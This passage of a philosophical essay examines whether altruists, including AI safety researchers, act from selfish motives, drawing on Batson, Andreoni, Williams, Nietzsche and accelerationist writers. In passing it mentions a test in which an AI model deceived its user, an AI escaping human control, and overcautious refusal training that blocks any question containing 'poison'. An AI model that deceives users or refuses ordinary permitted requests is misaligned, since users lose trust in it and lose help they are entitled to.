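Students with little empathy mostly left when leaving was easy, as Mandeville would expect. Students with more empathy tended to help whether or not leaving was easy. Batson's team found the same pattern in several further experiments. In one, though, they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even the empathetic ones tended to leave if it was easy. Batson can accept this, because an ultimate desire to help doesn't have to be stronger than the desire to avoid pain. But it suggests that a fairly modest amount of pain could outweigh the altruism, if that is what it was.

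Another rival explanation is that people help because they fear disapproval. To test this, Batson's group gave students notes from "Janet", a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend, and asked whether they would spend time with her. Some students answered in sealed envelopes and were assured that nobody would learn of a refusal. Others knew that Janet and the experimenter would find out. In both conditions, students asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, so fear of disapproval can't explain why empathy made them more helpful.

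Egoists have replied that the empathetic students may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they left, so leaving would not have been an escape. Stocks and his colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people thought it would be to put the victim out of their minds, and empathy still led to helping. Other critics have argued that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so helping Elaine is a way of helping oneself. But they measured this blurring by asking people, for example, to choose between pairs of overlapping circles or to say how readily they would call themselves and the other person "we". Someone who picks the circles with the largest overlap is unlikely to think that she is Elaine.

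The experiments were also small. The 1981 study had about eleven people in each cell of the table, and many psychological findings from that period have since failed to replicate. However, McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) tested 680 people online and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping, though they did not confirm Batson's explanation of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who believes God punishes the hard-hearted has a selfish reason to help Janet even in secret. Batson's experiments don't rule out this motive, or the possibility that the students were following a rule about helping people in need. Batson uses the name "principlism" for motivation whose ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number. He knew of no clear evidence that such motivation exists or that it doesn't.

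An effective altruist who ultimately wants to uphold the principle of doing the most good isn't an egoist, but isn't quite an altruist on the standard account either. Batson's results concern empathy for one visible person, made stronger by that person's resemblance to the helper. They give good reason to doubt that all helping is selfish, but they are very little evidence about the motives of people who work on behalf of billions of strangers, most of whom they will never see and some of whom don't exist yet.

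### The warm glow of giving

Economists approach the question through money. Around 1990 the American economist James Andreoni proposed a model in which a donor divides their wealth between private consumption, *x*, and a gift, *g*. The charity's total income, *G*, is that gift plus everything that other people give. The donor's satisfaction is

U = U(x, G, g).

Donors who care only about the total a charity receives, and not separately about their own gift, don't mind where the money comes from. Andreoni called them pure altruists. Donors who care about their own gift get what he called a "warm glow" from the act of giving. He thought most people care about both, and described their altruism as impure.

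A pure altruist and someone who wants the glow can respond differently when a tax replaces their donation. Suppose a woman plans to give $100 to a malaria charity, which would bring its income to $1,000. The government then taxes her $100 and passes it to the charity. If she is a pure altruist, she will now give nothing, because the charity still has $1,000 and she has as much left to spend as she had planned. If she wants the glow, she will probably still give something, since paying a tax doesn't feel like giving.

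In a laboratory game that Andreoni ran in 1993, compulsory contributions displaced only about 71 per cent of voluntary ones, where pure altruism implied 100 per cent. In 2008, Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman arranged for a charity to receive the same total whatever the participant gave. About 57 per cent of participants gave anyway, and the average gift was 20 per cent of the money they had. In a 2017 study, however, Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie varied how much a charity already had from other sources and found that the warm glow was weak and that people gave mainly out of concern for the recipients.

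"Warm glow" is also a misleading name for the term *g* in Andreoni's equation, which represents people's concern for their own giving, whatever the reason for it. They may enjoy giving, think it is their duty, or think it unfair to leave the cost to others. Stich and his colleagues find it hard to classify the desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering as either selfish or altruistic, and much of the warm glow may come from similar desires.

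Effective altruists do fairly well on this test, at least in principle. A person who leaves a problem because others are already working on it is acting like Andreoni's pure altruist. But people who chose AI safety when it was neglected, and have stayed now that it is well funded, need to be able to say what their own work still adds. Many of them probably can. If they can't, it looks more as though they care about *g*, their own contribution.

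### Showing off

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Kevin Simler, a writer and programmer, argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people give to charity largely to advertise themselves. A gift shows potential friends, allies and partners that the giver has money to spare and cares about others. They think people hide this motive from themselves because people are more convincing when they are sincere.

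Their evidence is that donors behave as if results hardly mattered. Only about 1 per cent of donations to public charities are anonymous, and few donors compare charities before choosing one. In one survey, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. These similar amounts are easier to explain if people wanted to be the kind of person who saves birds than if they wanted to save birds.

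Effective altruism looks like a reaction against this behaviour, since its members compare charities and care very much about the difference between 2,000 and 200,000. Hanson and Simler could answer that calculating is a good way to show off among people who admire calculation. This might also be why the movement's most engaged members rate AI higher than the rest do. But a signalling theory that explains both the sentimental donor and the calculating one risks fitting any behaviour, which was Feinberg's complaint about egoism. To be useful, the theory has to specify the audience, so that researchers can check whether people behave differently when that audience isn't watching.

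The reason a trait evolved can also differ from what a person wants. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". But Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson have pointed out that natural selection could well lead parents to want their children's welfare for its own sake, because such parents leave more descendants. Likewise, compassion might have evolved because it attracts allies, and a compassionate person might never think about gaining them.

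The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers*, accepts most of the charge that altruism is signalling but denies that the charge does much damage. He was replying to vitalists, who think a society should pursue strength and glory more than happiness, and that altruism undermines this by spending resources on the sick. Alexander grants that people become altruists to confirm an identity as kind, but he thinks vitalists are signalling too, to confirm an identity as tough. Both can go wrong as a result. An altruist may plead for mercy for serial killers because feeling for them takes exceptional compassion, and a vitalist may praise war because only a very hard-headed person would.

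Alexander does not think that selfishness is any more genuine either. He put off some tax forms for over a year, although they would have brought in a few hundred extra dollars a month. He does his taxes until he no longer feels like a loser and then stops, which suggests that being sensible about money is also partly a performance.

Alexander, following the writer Katja Grace, advises people to pretend properly. Pretending does harm when it replaces the work, as when someone stares at a tax form for an hour and counts that as an hour's effort. He therefore advises people to let themselves feel good only in proportion to how many people they have actually helped, and to join a community that awards status the same way. If someone does this carefully enough, he says, the difference between pretending to have a virtue and having it "shrinks to zero".

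This view has some merit. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that a person can learn to want others' good by being rewarded for it, and that the desire may then be ultimate despite its selfish source. Many parents teach children to share in roughly this way. But "zero" seems too strong. Someone whose deepest aim is to be admired for helping will help only as long as helping brings admiration. With malaria nets, it is fairly easy to keep admiration tied to helping, since researchers can count the deaths. In AI safety, nobody can count the catastrophes that didn't happen, so a community may end up rewarding work that merely looks impressive, and a careful pretender would have no way to notice.

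### Caring about being good

Some people who want neither money nor applause may still be thinking mainly about themselves, because what they care about is being good. Bernard Williams examined this fault in his paper *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976).

Williams was defending people who refuse to do terrible things even when doing them would lead to a better overall outcome. In his most famous example, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Utilitarians think Jim should accept, and some suspect that if he refuses, he cares more about keeping his hands clean than about nineteen lives. Williams asked when that suspicion is fair.

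Williams's answer depends on what the person is concerned with. A generous person thinks about someone's need and responds to it. A morally self-indulgent person cares less about others than about his own caring. Williams compared him to someone who is more in love with being in love than with anyone in particular. If Jim refuses because he can't bring himself to kill an innocent man, his concern is with the man, but if he refuses because he can't bear to become a killer, his concern has begun to turn towards himself.

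Williams thought that people can think about themselves without fault, as when they ask what a decent person would do because they want to get it right. He saw a fault when their concern turns from other people to themselves, and he thought that this eventually affects what they do. Though he wrote about people who refuse to maximise the good, someone who tries to maximise it can have the same fault if they are in love with the idea of being the person who saved the world.

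Henry Spira is a good test case. He campaigned for civil rights and then for animals, and in 1980 he led a campaign against Revlon's testing of cosmetics in rabbits' eyes. When Spira was dying of cancer, Peter Singer asked him why he had spent his life working for others. Spira answered that people want their lives to amount to more than "consuming products and producing garbage". He added that they like to look back and say they have done their best to make the world better for others, and asked what greater motivation there could be than reducing pain and suffering.

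Most of that answer is about how a life looks to the person who lived it, so a suspicious reader could conclude that Spira acted out of self-interest. But Singer had asked a dying man about himself, and it was natural for him to give a personal answer. Butler's argument also counts in Spira's favour, because looking back on a life spent reducing suffering is satisfying only to someone who thinks that suffering matters. Spira chose that work even though he could have found meaning in many other ways, such as collecting stamps.

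His conduct is better evidence than his answer. Spira negotiated with the companies he opposed, and after Revlon agreed to pay for research into alternatives, he was happy to let it take credit. Some other activists thought he compromised too much. A man concerned mainly with his own purity would have been more comfortable continuing to denounce Revlon, regardless of the effect on the rabbits. Spira seems to pass Williams's test, while also having some ordinary human interest in his own story.

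### Does doing good excuse doing harm?

If people do good to think well of themselves, they might relax once they have done enough of it. Psychologists call this moral licensing. In a 2009 study, Sonya Sachdeva and her colleagues asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using a list of kind, neutral or unkind words, and then invited them to donate to charity. Students given kind words offered $1.07 on average, those given neutral words $2.71, and those given unkind words $5.30.

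The idea caught on, but the evidence for it has not held up so well. A critic could argue that a person who believes she is preventing human extinction has enormous moral credit, and might use it to excuse a good deal of lying or ambition. But when Irene Blanken and her colleagues repeated the study in three larger samples, they did not find the effect. In 2015 the same group combined 91 studies and found a small to medium average effect (0.31 standard deviations), but published studies reported bigger effects than unpublished ones. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this bias with two methods, one of which reduced the average effect to 0.18 and the other to zero.

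Amanda Rotella and her colleagues have since combined 111 experiments, with 19,335 participants in total, on whether people slacken off after a good deed. The effect was 0.61 standard deviations when someone else had observed the good deed, but only 0.14 when no one had. This suggests that people who slacken off are mostly relying on their reputation rather than a private sense of their own virtue. If so, the research supports Hanson and Simler more than the charge of moral self-indulgence. It also suggests that the risk is greatest for people whose good works are well known. However, the experiments did not study people who had spent ten years working on AI safety, and a stingy donation after a writing exercise is weak evidence that someone will excuse their own conduct throughout a career.

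### What would count against a particular altruist?

The claim that all altruism is self-interested does badly whenever it can be tested. Some people still help without the benefits that egoists say helpers seek, such as relief from distress or the good opinion of others. Egoists who won't name a benefit are no longer making a claim about anyone's motives. Fear of God remains a possible explanation for Batson's results, but it fits poorly with effective altruism, which has many atheists.

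The more modest charge is that people who do good also want to look good and feel good. This is true of most donors, and there is no reason to think people who worry about AI are different. How much these motives matter in a particular case depends on what the person does when they conflict with the good of others.

Some situations could help show whether the doctor at the AI laboratory is motivated by altruism or self-interest. She might have to choose between publishing a clever paper under her own name and spending six months checking a colleague's dull but important test. A rival team might solve the problem she has worked on for years, or she might learn that the danger was never as great as she had thought. Anyone would feel a pang at losing their life's work, so the pang alone would prove little. But if she cares about the people she set out to protect, she should mostly be relieved.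 If she looks for reasons to believe that they are still in danger, her critics will have a point.

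## What did Nietzsche hold against altruism?

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) suspected many altruists of deceiving themselves, but he also asked whether altruism would deserve admiration even if it were perfectly sincere.

Nietzsche scattered his objections to altruism through *The Gay Science* (1882, enlarged in 1887), *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–5), *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) and *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), and never combined them into a single argument. He sometimes questions the sincerity of altruists or of the people who praise them, but most of his objections concern the value of altruism or the harm it does, and these would apply even to a sincere altruist.

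### Who gains when people praise selflessness?

In section 21 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche asks why people praise virtues such as diligence and obedience, which he thinks mostly harm the person who has them. A diligent man ruins his eyesight, and a devoted young man works himself to death. Nietzsche says society regrets the young man's death because it has lost a useful instrument, but would have regretted it more if he had put his own development first. He writes, "The 'neighbour' praises unselfishness because he profits by it!" An unselfish neighbour would refuse to let anyone come to harm for his benefit. Nietzsche concludes that the morality of selflessness contradicts itself, since people preach it for selfish reasons.

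Hospital managers who praise their nurses' devotion while leaving half the shifts unfilled are a fair modern example. The argument gives reason to doubt the managers' sincerity, but the nurse may still care about her patients. It also doesn't cover everyone who praises her, since some people admire a nurse who will never treat them. Nietzsche himself says that someone could preach self-sacrifice consistently if they gave up their own advantage by doing so. A person who gives away a tenth of their income and urges others to do the same comes fairly close. The argument works better as advice to the nurse to ask who benefits from her exhaustion.

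### Kindness and the feeling of power

In section 13 of the same book, Nietzsche makes the more sweeping claim that we do people good or harm to exercise power over them, and "that is all we care for!" We hurt those who don't yet feel our power, because pain makes people ask where it came from. We are kind to those who already depend on us, because contented dependants will side with us against our enemies. Pity, he adds, is most pleasant for people who have little pride and no prospect of great conquests, since anyone who is suffering is "easy booty".

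The third essay of the *Genealogy* describes how religious leaders use this pleasure. Nietzsche's "ascetic priest", who teaches people to find meaning in self-denial, treats depression in his congregation. One remedy he prescribes is love of one's neighbour in small doses, because giving presents, comforting and helping all bring a slight feeling of superiority. Nietzsche thought that early Christian groups in the Roman world, whose members helped one another with poverty, sickness and burial, used this remedy deliberately.

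These passages attack the helper's sincerity. The theory is as hard to test as psychological egoism if it is meant to cover everyone, since Nietzsche says that even martyrs sacrifice their lives to their longing for power. But it is surely true of some helpers, and the kind of help they prefer may reveal their motive. A man who enjoys having dependants will happily keep paying his nephew's rent, but may be less keen to help him find a job.

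Nietzsche also doesn't think wanting power is a fault. In the passage about the priest, he describes the will to power as the strongest and most life-affirming drive, and he accepts that small kindnesses do console people. If kindness expresses that drive, this should embarrass only those who think a good deed must be selfless. Anderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, finds Nietzsche's deeper complaints in his attack on the assumption behind compassion that suffering is always bad.

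### A morality born of ressentiment

Nietzsche thought that the moral ideas behind altruism had an unflattering history. In section 260 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he distinguishes two basic types of morality, which he says often coexist, even in one person. "Master morality" begins with a ruling class that admires itself. The rulers call their own courage, pride and truthfulness "good", and then call people who lack these qualities "bad", meaning contemptible. "Slave morality" begins with the people the rulers oppress, who call the powerful "evil", meaning frightening, and think a good person is above all harmless.

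The *Genealogy* adds a motive, which Nietzsche calls *ressentiment*: the stored-up hostility of people too weak to act on it. The oppressed could not defeat their masters, so they condemned them and came to see their own weakness as a virtue. In Nietzsche's fable, lambs resent the birds of prey that carry them off, and decide that the birds are evil and that whoever is least like them, such as a lamb, must be good. Nietzsche objects that a lamb deserves no credit for sparing the birds, because it could not have harmed them. Slave morality hides this by treating strength as something the strong could choose not to use, so that the weak can claim to have chosen gentleness.

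If the strong came to accept these values, they would be ashamed of their strength, and the weak would have their revenge. Anderson thinks Nietzsche shows convincingly that something like master morality dominated the ancient Mediterranean world, but admits that the rest of the story can be hard to accept, especially as an explanation of modern altruism. He still thinks two pieces of evidence should trouble an open-minded reader. One is the relish with which many Christian writers, such as Tertullian, described the torments of the damned, which is strange in a religion of love. The other is how often moral indignation stops being about the wrong that provoked it and becomes a general wish to see someone suffer.

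But both are evidence about condemnation, and people can help a sick stranger without condemning anybody. *Beyond Good and Evil* also suggests that the oppressed valued pity, patience and "the obliging hand ready to help" because these qualities were the most useful to them and almost their only means of enduring their lives. That explanation doesn't require any hatred. It even gives a fairly good reason to value kindness, since people who suffered a great deal found that it helped.

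Scholars also disagree about who led the revolt. Huddleston (2014) writes in *Consecration to Culture* that most readers see it as the slaves' own cunning scheme, whereas he and Bernard Reginster think that priests invented the new morality and imposed it on slaves and nobles alike. On their reading, the slaves are partly victims of slave morality.

Nietzsche uses the story of ressentiment to argue that altruism was insincere in its origins, and so to attack the idea that it is valuable. The story doesn't show that any particular altruist today is resentful.

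### How pity can harm

In section 338 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche asks whether compassion is good for the people who receive it. His objection would hold even if every helper were sincere. He says that what we suffer from most deeply is almost incomprehensible to others, even to someone who eats at the same table. A compassionate person sees only that we are in pain, "knows nothing of all the inner consequences and complications" of our misfortune, and thinks the quickest help is the best. But misfortune may close old wounds, or make a person give up a way of life that no longer suited them.

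Suppose a woman's business fails after ten years, and a well-meaning, wealthy friend immediately offers to pay her debts and reopen it. The woman may have begun to see that she never liked the work, and might have become sure of it if she had been left alone for a few months. By treating her trouble as a simple lack of money, the friend makes it harder for her to decide what the failure meant.

Anderson, drawing on work by Christopher Janaway, explains Nietzsche's objection to compassion. If pleasure and pain are not the only things that matter, how bad an episode of suffering is depends partly on its role in the person's life, since it may help them grow or achieve something. On this view, compassion is presumptuous, because an outsider decides what the suffering is worth, and misguided, because it may deprive the sufferer of a chance to benefit from it. In section 225 of *Beyond Good and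 Evil*, Nietzsche goes further and claims that "the discipline of suffering, of great suffering" alone has produced every human advance so far.

Nietzsche thought pity was bad for the helper too. He argued that someone is always calling for help, and that answering is a respectable way to avoid a harder task of one's own. He wrote that people rush off to war with secret delight because it gives them permission to give up their aims. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, he similarly wrote that one person goes to his neighbour to look for himself and another to lose himself.

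This is a good argument against a certain kind of interfering friend, but a much weaker one against preventing disease, because a two-year-old who dies of malaria cannot grow through the experience. Nietzsche's claim about great suffering also relies on the people who came through it. Those who were broken by it left no books or symphonies, so suffering looks more productive than it probably is. Even where suffering does help, neither a friend nor a philosopher can easily know that in advance.

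### The last man

Nietzsche's fifth objection is about what would happen if altruists succeeded. In the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Zarathustra warns a crowd about the "last man", the most contemptible of human beings, who wants warmth, mild entertainment and a long life, and no longer understands what longing is. The last men say they have invented happiness. Zarathustra expects his listeners to be horrified, but they beg him to turn them into last men.

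Nietzsche objected partly to the altruist's goal. He denied that happiness, if it means comfort, is worth making the purpose of a life or a society. Leiter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, notes that this idea of happiness may be unfair to utilitarians such as Mill, who had a richer one, but thinks it may describe quite well what most people hope for.

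Nietzsche also objected to altruism's effects, because he thought the pursuit of comfort would prevent human greatness. Leiter raises a difficulty he calls the "Harm Puzzle". A morality that tells people to relieve suffering could easily make exceptions. If a young Goethe would be better off with some hardship, anyone who cares about his wellbeing should let him have it. Leiter answers that Nietzsche was criticising a moral culture, whatever the theory would permit. If people with great talents grow up in a culture that treats suffering as an evil and happiness as the point of life, they may spend their energy feeling sorry for themselves and looking for relief instead of working.

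That is a causal claim. Leiter finds it plausible, but neither he nor Nietzsche offers much evidence for it beyond examples of great artists who suffered. Poverty and illness also waste talent, probably on a much larger scale. But the argument doesn't depend on anyone being insincere or resentful, and altruists can't avoid the question of what they want people's lives to be like once the suffering has gone.

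### Does a morality's history refute it?

The genetic fallacy is treating a belief's origin as proof that the belief is false. A man may believe that his brother-in-law's restaurant is filthy only because he dislikes his brother-in-law, but the kitchen may still be filthy, and the way to find out is to inspect it. Anyone who argues that helping others is worthless because resentful slaves once praised it commits this fallacy.

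In section 345 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche criticises historians who expose the foolish opinions behind a morality and think they have criticised the morality itself. If a morality grew out of an error, he says, discovering this would not even touch the question of its worth, just as a medicine's worth to a sick person doesn't depend on whether the patient thinks about medicine scientifically or "as an old wife would". He also claimed no certainty for his own history. In the preface to the *Genealogy*, he says of an earlier book on the origin of morality that he had wanted to replace the improbable with the more probable, "possibly one error with another".

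But a genealogy, a history of how people came to hold a value, can remove unearned trust in that value. In section 335 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche imagines someone who knows that an action is right because his conscience tells him so, and asks why he believes his conscience. Perhaps he has never questioned what he learned as a child, or perhaps doing what he calls his duty has so far brought him "bread and honours". To extend Nietzsche's comparison with medicine, a patient who trusts a pill because of a glowing leaflet may learn that the manufacturer wrote the leaflet. The pill may still work, but the patient now needs another reason to think so.

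How much an altruist loses in this way depends on what else supports the belief. Someone who thinks selflessness is good only because it has always felt noble may lose a lot, but someone who can point to what a child loses by dying of malaria loses much less, since the child's loss doesn't depend on how anyone came to care about it. Nietzsche could still ask whether relieving suffering is as important as altruists suppose, but he would then have to rely on his arguments about pity and the last man, without help from his history of morality.

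The same suspicion applies to Nietzsche. Leiter sees reason to believe he was generalising from his own illness, because his worst periods of pain coincided with his most productive ones. He boasted of having thought with perfect clarity through a three-day migraine. He therefore had an obvious motive to believe that suffering makes people profound. To conclude from this that he was wrong would be the genetic fallacy, but we need more than his word that he was right. On Leiter's reading, Nietzsche might have agreed, because he claimed no special authority for his own values.

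### Whose lives did he care about?

Most scholars agree that Nietzsche was some kind of perfectionist, meaning that he thought excellence and achievement, more than comfort or pleasure, make a life or a culture good. They disagree about whose excellence he meant. Leiter says Nietzsche cared about a few "higher men", and his favourite examples were Goethe, Beethoven, Napoleon and himself. On this view, Nietzsche's basic complaint is that a morality that suits most people harms exceptional people when it applies to everybody.

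Reginster emphasises power, which he understands as overcoming resistance. Anderson explains that a person who wants to overcome resistance must also want there to be some. A climber who wants to climb a difficult mountain doesn't want someone to flatten it. Leiter thinks Nietzsche values suffering only as a means to great achievements, but on Reginster's account some difficulty is part of what makes the achievement good. An altruist who removed every obstacle would then remove something people need.

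Huddleston thinks Nietzsche had something to offer ordinary people. Nietzsche denied that human beings have equal worth simply because they are human. In Huddleston's account, people have to earn their worth, and those without great talent can earn it by serving a great culture. On this view, it is better to build the pyramids as a slave, or to sweep Beethoven's floor, than to be comfortable and free in a culture that achieves nothing. Huddleston argues that for Nietzsche, people who served in this way would be flourishing even if they didn't want this life or believe it was good for them.

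These readings lead to different objections to altruism. If Leiter is right, an altruist can reply that relieving the suffering of billions justifies a real loss to a few geniuses. Huddleston's Nietzsche denies that the billions gain very much, since comfort is a poor substitute for taking part in something great. That is a more serious challenge because it disputes what is good for the people the altruist wants to help.

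Nietzsche's view also has an ugly side. He wrote in *Beyond Good and Evil* that every improvement of humanity has come from aristocratic societies that needed slavery "in some sense or other", and that a healthy aristocracy accepts the sacrifice of countless people with a good conscience. Huddleston argues that Nietzsche used "slavery" broadly, for any life spent in the service of a culture, but he admits that the view may still unsettle readers. Someone too ill or disabled to contribute would apparently have no worth of this kind. A mason who was proud of his cathedral plausibly had a better life than a bored millionaire, but a slave who died hauling stone for a pyramid had no choice, and it is hard to see how he benefited from it.

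One version of the dispute concerns how far Nietzsche kept his faith in culture. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Huddleston's later book, *Nietzsche on the Decadence and Flourishing of Culture*, quotes Huddleston as saying that, for more recent cultures, Nietzsche emphasises a few great individuals as "isolated pillars". The reviewer takes this as an admission that the individualist reading was right.

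### Giving from abundance

Nietzsche did not want people to stop helping each other. The noble person in *Beyond Good and Evil* also helps the unfortunate, but from an overflow of power and hardly ever from pity. Near the end of the original edition of *The Gay Science*, Zarathustra comes down from his mountain because he is weary of his wisdom, like a bee that has gathered too much honey, and needs "hands outstretched to take it". Nietzsche also approved of helping friends, if one fully understands their distress and shares their hopes. He wanted to make his friends braver and more cheerful, and to teach people to share joy as well as sorrow.

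Nietzsche accepted much of ordinary morality's advice. Huddleston quotes a passage from *Daybreak* (1881) in which he says that only a fool would deny that many actions people call moral "ought to be done and encouraged", though he thought people should do them for different reasons. Huddleston also cites a line in *The Antichrist* where Nietzsche says it is simply the duty of exceptional people to treat mediocre ones more tenderly than they treat themselves.

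Giving of this kind avoids several of Nietzsche's complaints, since the giver doesn't have to feel resentment or see the recipient as pitiable. But it may not be altruism in the ordinary sense, because a person can give out of abundance without wanting anyone else's good for its own sake. It also gives strangers little protection. Zarathustra gives what he has too much of, which is wisdom, and that may not help people with malaria. Someone who starts from what they need and looks for the cheapest way to provide it is more likely to give them bednets.

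## Does Nietzsche's critique apply to work on AI safety?

Nietzsche complained mostly about people who rush to relieve suffering. AI safety researchers seldom do that, because they are trying to prevent harm to people who are currently fine. His objections to pity therefore don't obviously apply to them. His modern admirers use him against effective altruists in other ways, and some of their arguments are better than others.

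### The new priesthood

The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, in *The high priests of effective altruism*, accepts the movement's basic idea that people who give to charity should choose causes that pass a cost-benefit test. He objects to what happened to the academics who took it up. They considered themselves more rational and less biased than the average person, and Anomaly admits that they were sometimes right, because they made a conscious effort to correct their biases. But they also spent their time with colleagues who shared an increasingly rigid outlook. He thinks people in that position can easily decide that lying to their donors, or to themselves, is acceptable if enough good would come of it.

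Anomaly believes that Bankman-Fried's money helped turn MacAskill into the kind of priest Nietzsche warned about. Nietzsche wrote in *The Antichrist* that as long as people regard the priest as a higher kind of human being, "there can be no answer to the ..."

The part about groupthink is plausible, though it applies to any close-knit group of clever people. The part about MacAskill is much weaker. Bankman-Fried gave tens of millions of dollars to the movement, but his fraud doesn't show that anyone who received the money had decided lying was acceptable.

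Nietzsche's priest tells people why they suffer and offers a remedy that only he can supply. AI safety researchers who warn of a danger that few outsiders can assess, and ask for money and authority to deal with it, are in a somewhat similar position. But sceptics can check some of the researchers' claims, for example by repeating a test in which an AI model deceived its user, whereas nobody can check the priest's claims about the afterlife. The comparison is fairer when a researcher estimates the chance of human extinction this century, since nobody can check that estimate in time to use it.

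Nietzsche also called the priest a poisoner of life. The charge seems misplaced against people who are trying to keep humanity alive, though it would suit a longtermist who thought that everyone now living hardly mattered compared with the trillions to come.

### Strength and the sick

Walt Bismarck, a pseudonymous right-wing blogger, is one of the vitalists Scott Alexander was answering. He holds that vital energy and productive conflict do far more for a civilisation than happiness does, and that people are entitled to favour their own group. While arguing in the comments on Alexander's blog, he said that money spent on malaria nets should go to projects such as colonising Mars. Alexander reports in *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers* that Bismarck compares the final result of altruism to *WALL-E*, the animated film in which robots wait on obese humans who do nothing for themselves.

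Alexander describes a similar type of commenter in *Everyone's A Based Post-Christian Vitalist Until The Grooming Gangs Show Up*. This person thinks our moral impulse is to help our family, friends and perhaps our village, and that worrying about starving children in a distant country is a misfire of that impulse, like an auto-immune disease.

Almost none of this applies to work on AI safety. An AI that escaped human control would be as dangerous to a vitalist's own children as to anyone else's, and it might well be able to reach Mars. Somebody who cares only about his own country still has good reason to want AI developers to be careful. The *WALL-E* comparison is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what would happen to people if a powerful AI behaved exactly as its makers intended.

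### Is caution a kind of weakness?

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. According to City Journal's *Was Nietzsche a Techno-Optimist*, they chose their name as a play on effective altruism. They tend to see caution about AI as fear of greatness.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, he lists "existential risk" among the names for a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life". He likens delaying AI to murder on the grounds that AI will prevent deaths, so whoever delays it is responsible for the people it would have saved. He is arguing as an altruist would, by counting lives, and his argument depends on a factual claim that many effective altruists dispute, that AI is far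 more likely to save people than to kill them.

People can also favour delay out of ambition. Suppose that an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of doubling everyone's remaining years and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone at once, and that five more years of work would cut the danger to 2 per cent. If the company launches now, a woman with 40 years left can expect 72 more years on average (90 per cent of 80). If it waits, she can expect 73.6 (five years plus 98 per cent of 70). She should prefer the delay, and she doesn't have to be a coward to do so, since she wants the longer life and gives harms no extra weight. But a man with two years left would die during the wait, while an immediate launch would give him 3.6 years on average. Andreessen's complaint is serious in his case, and if the danger were small enough or the wait long enough, the woman should prefer an immediate launch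 too.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked at Google X, started e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Joe Lonsdale presents e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements". Mother Jones reports that Verdon's account called giving to charity a waste because a charity doesn't sustain itself and grow as a company does.

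Accelerationists of this kind try to support their view with physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of the movement's founding texts, starts from the idea that life began because matter rearranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings. It concludes that the universe favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, which capture more energy, and that people should help this process along.

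Even if the physics is right, the last step doesn't follow. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, calls it the naturalistic fallacy, here the mistake of inferring that something is good because nature does it. A tumour also captures energy and grows, but that doesn't make it good. The contributor says accelerationists tend to reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you'll lose. That reply is defeatist, even though accelerationists pride themselves on strength. Nietzsche would probably have objected to it too, since he mocked the Stoics for wanting to live according to nature.

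Nick Land, the philosopher behind much of accelerationism, doesn't promise that people will benefit. He argues that natural selection made everything we value by killing off nearly everything else, and that whatever escapes selection decays. He also thinks the only goals that count in the end are those any intelligent agent would pursue, such as surviving, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent. If he is right, nobody has a good reason to hold back a superior mind for humanity's sake. When someone asked Land whether human experience mattered, he saw no reason to give it "any special priority", according to City Journal.

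Pointing out that people would die doesn't refute Land, because he isn't trying to save them. But his reasoning has gaps. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would also try to survive and become more intelligent, but only to make more paperclips. Every agent needs survival and intelligence as means, but it doesn't follow that they are the only ends. Nor does a brutal process have to continue to preserve what it produced. Plagues helped shape the human immune system, but that isn't a reason to bring them back.

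Land imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing it puts one's present values above thought itself. But Gandhi could reasonably refuse, because he cares about people whom the more intelligent Gandhi might not care about.

The writer Ozy Brennan provides a better test for weakness, which Alexander discusses in *Matt Yglesias Considered As The Nietzschean Superman*. The test is whether a corpse would achieve a person's goals better than the person could. Anxious people often have goals like this, such as not making anyone angry, not breaking rules and needing fewer things. Alexander associates slave morality with these goals, and with counting the harm an action does more heavily than the good.

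Some safety work fits that description. A company that trained its model to refuse every question containing the word "poison" would never help a poisoner, but it could achieve the same result by having no model at all. Preventing extinction is different because it can't be done by doing nothing. Many of the effective altruists who took up the cause also had the ambitious hope that human history would continue for another billion years.

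An individual researcher may still resent the rich and confident people who build AI. The leukaemia doctor who joined a laboratory's safety team would show some sign of this if she kept inventing new tests for a model that had passed every test she had asked for, or if she enjoyed watching a rival company fail. Her tests might still be good. Less cautious people can be resentful too. Nietzsche's nobles began by admiring themselves, but Andreessen begins his manifesto with the complaint that "we are being lied to" and includes a section called "The Enemy".

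### Excellence instead of comfort

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends effective altruism, noticed that most critics accept the movement's values and complain only that its members don't live up to them. He calls the core value beneficentrism, the view that helping others is among the most important things in life. He set out to find the best case against it.

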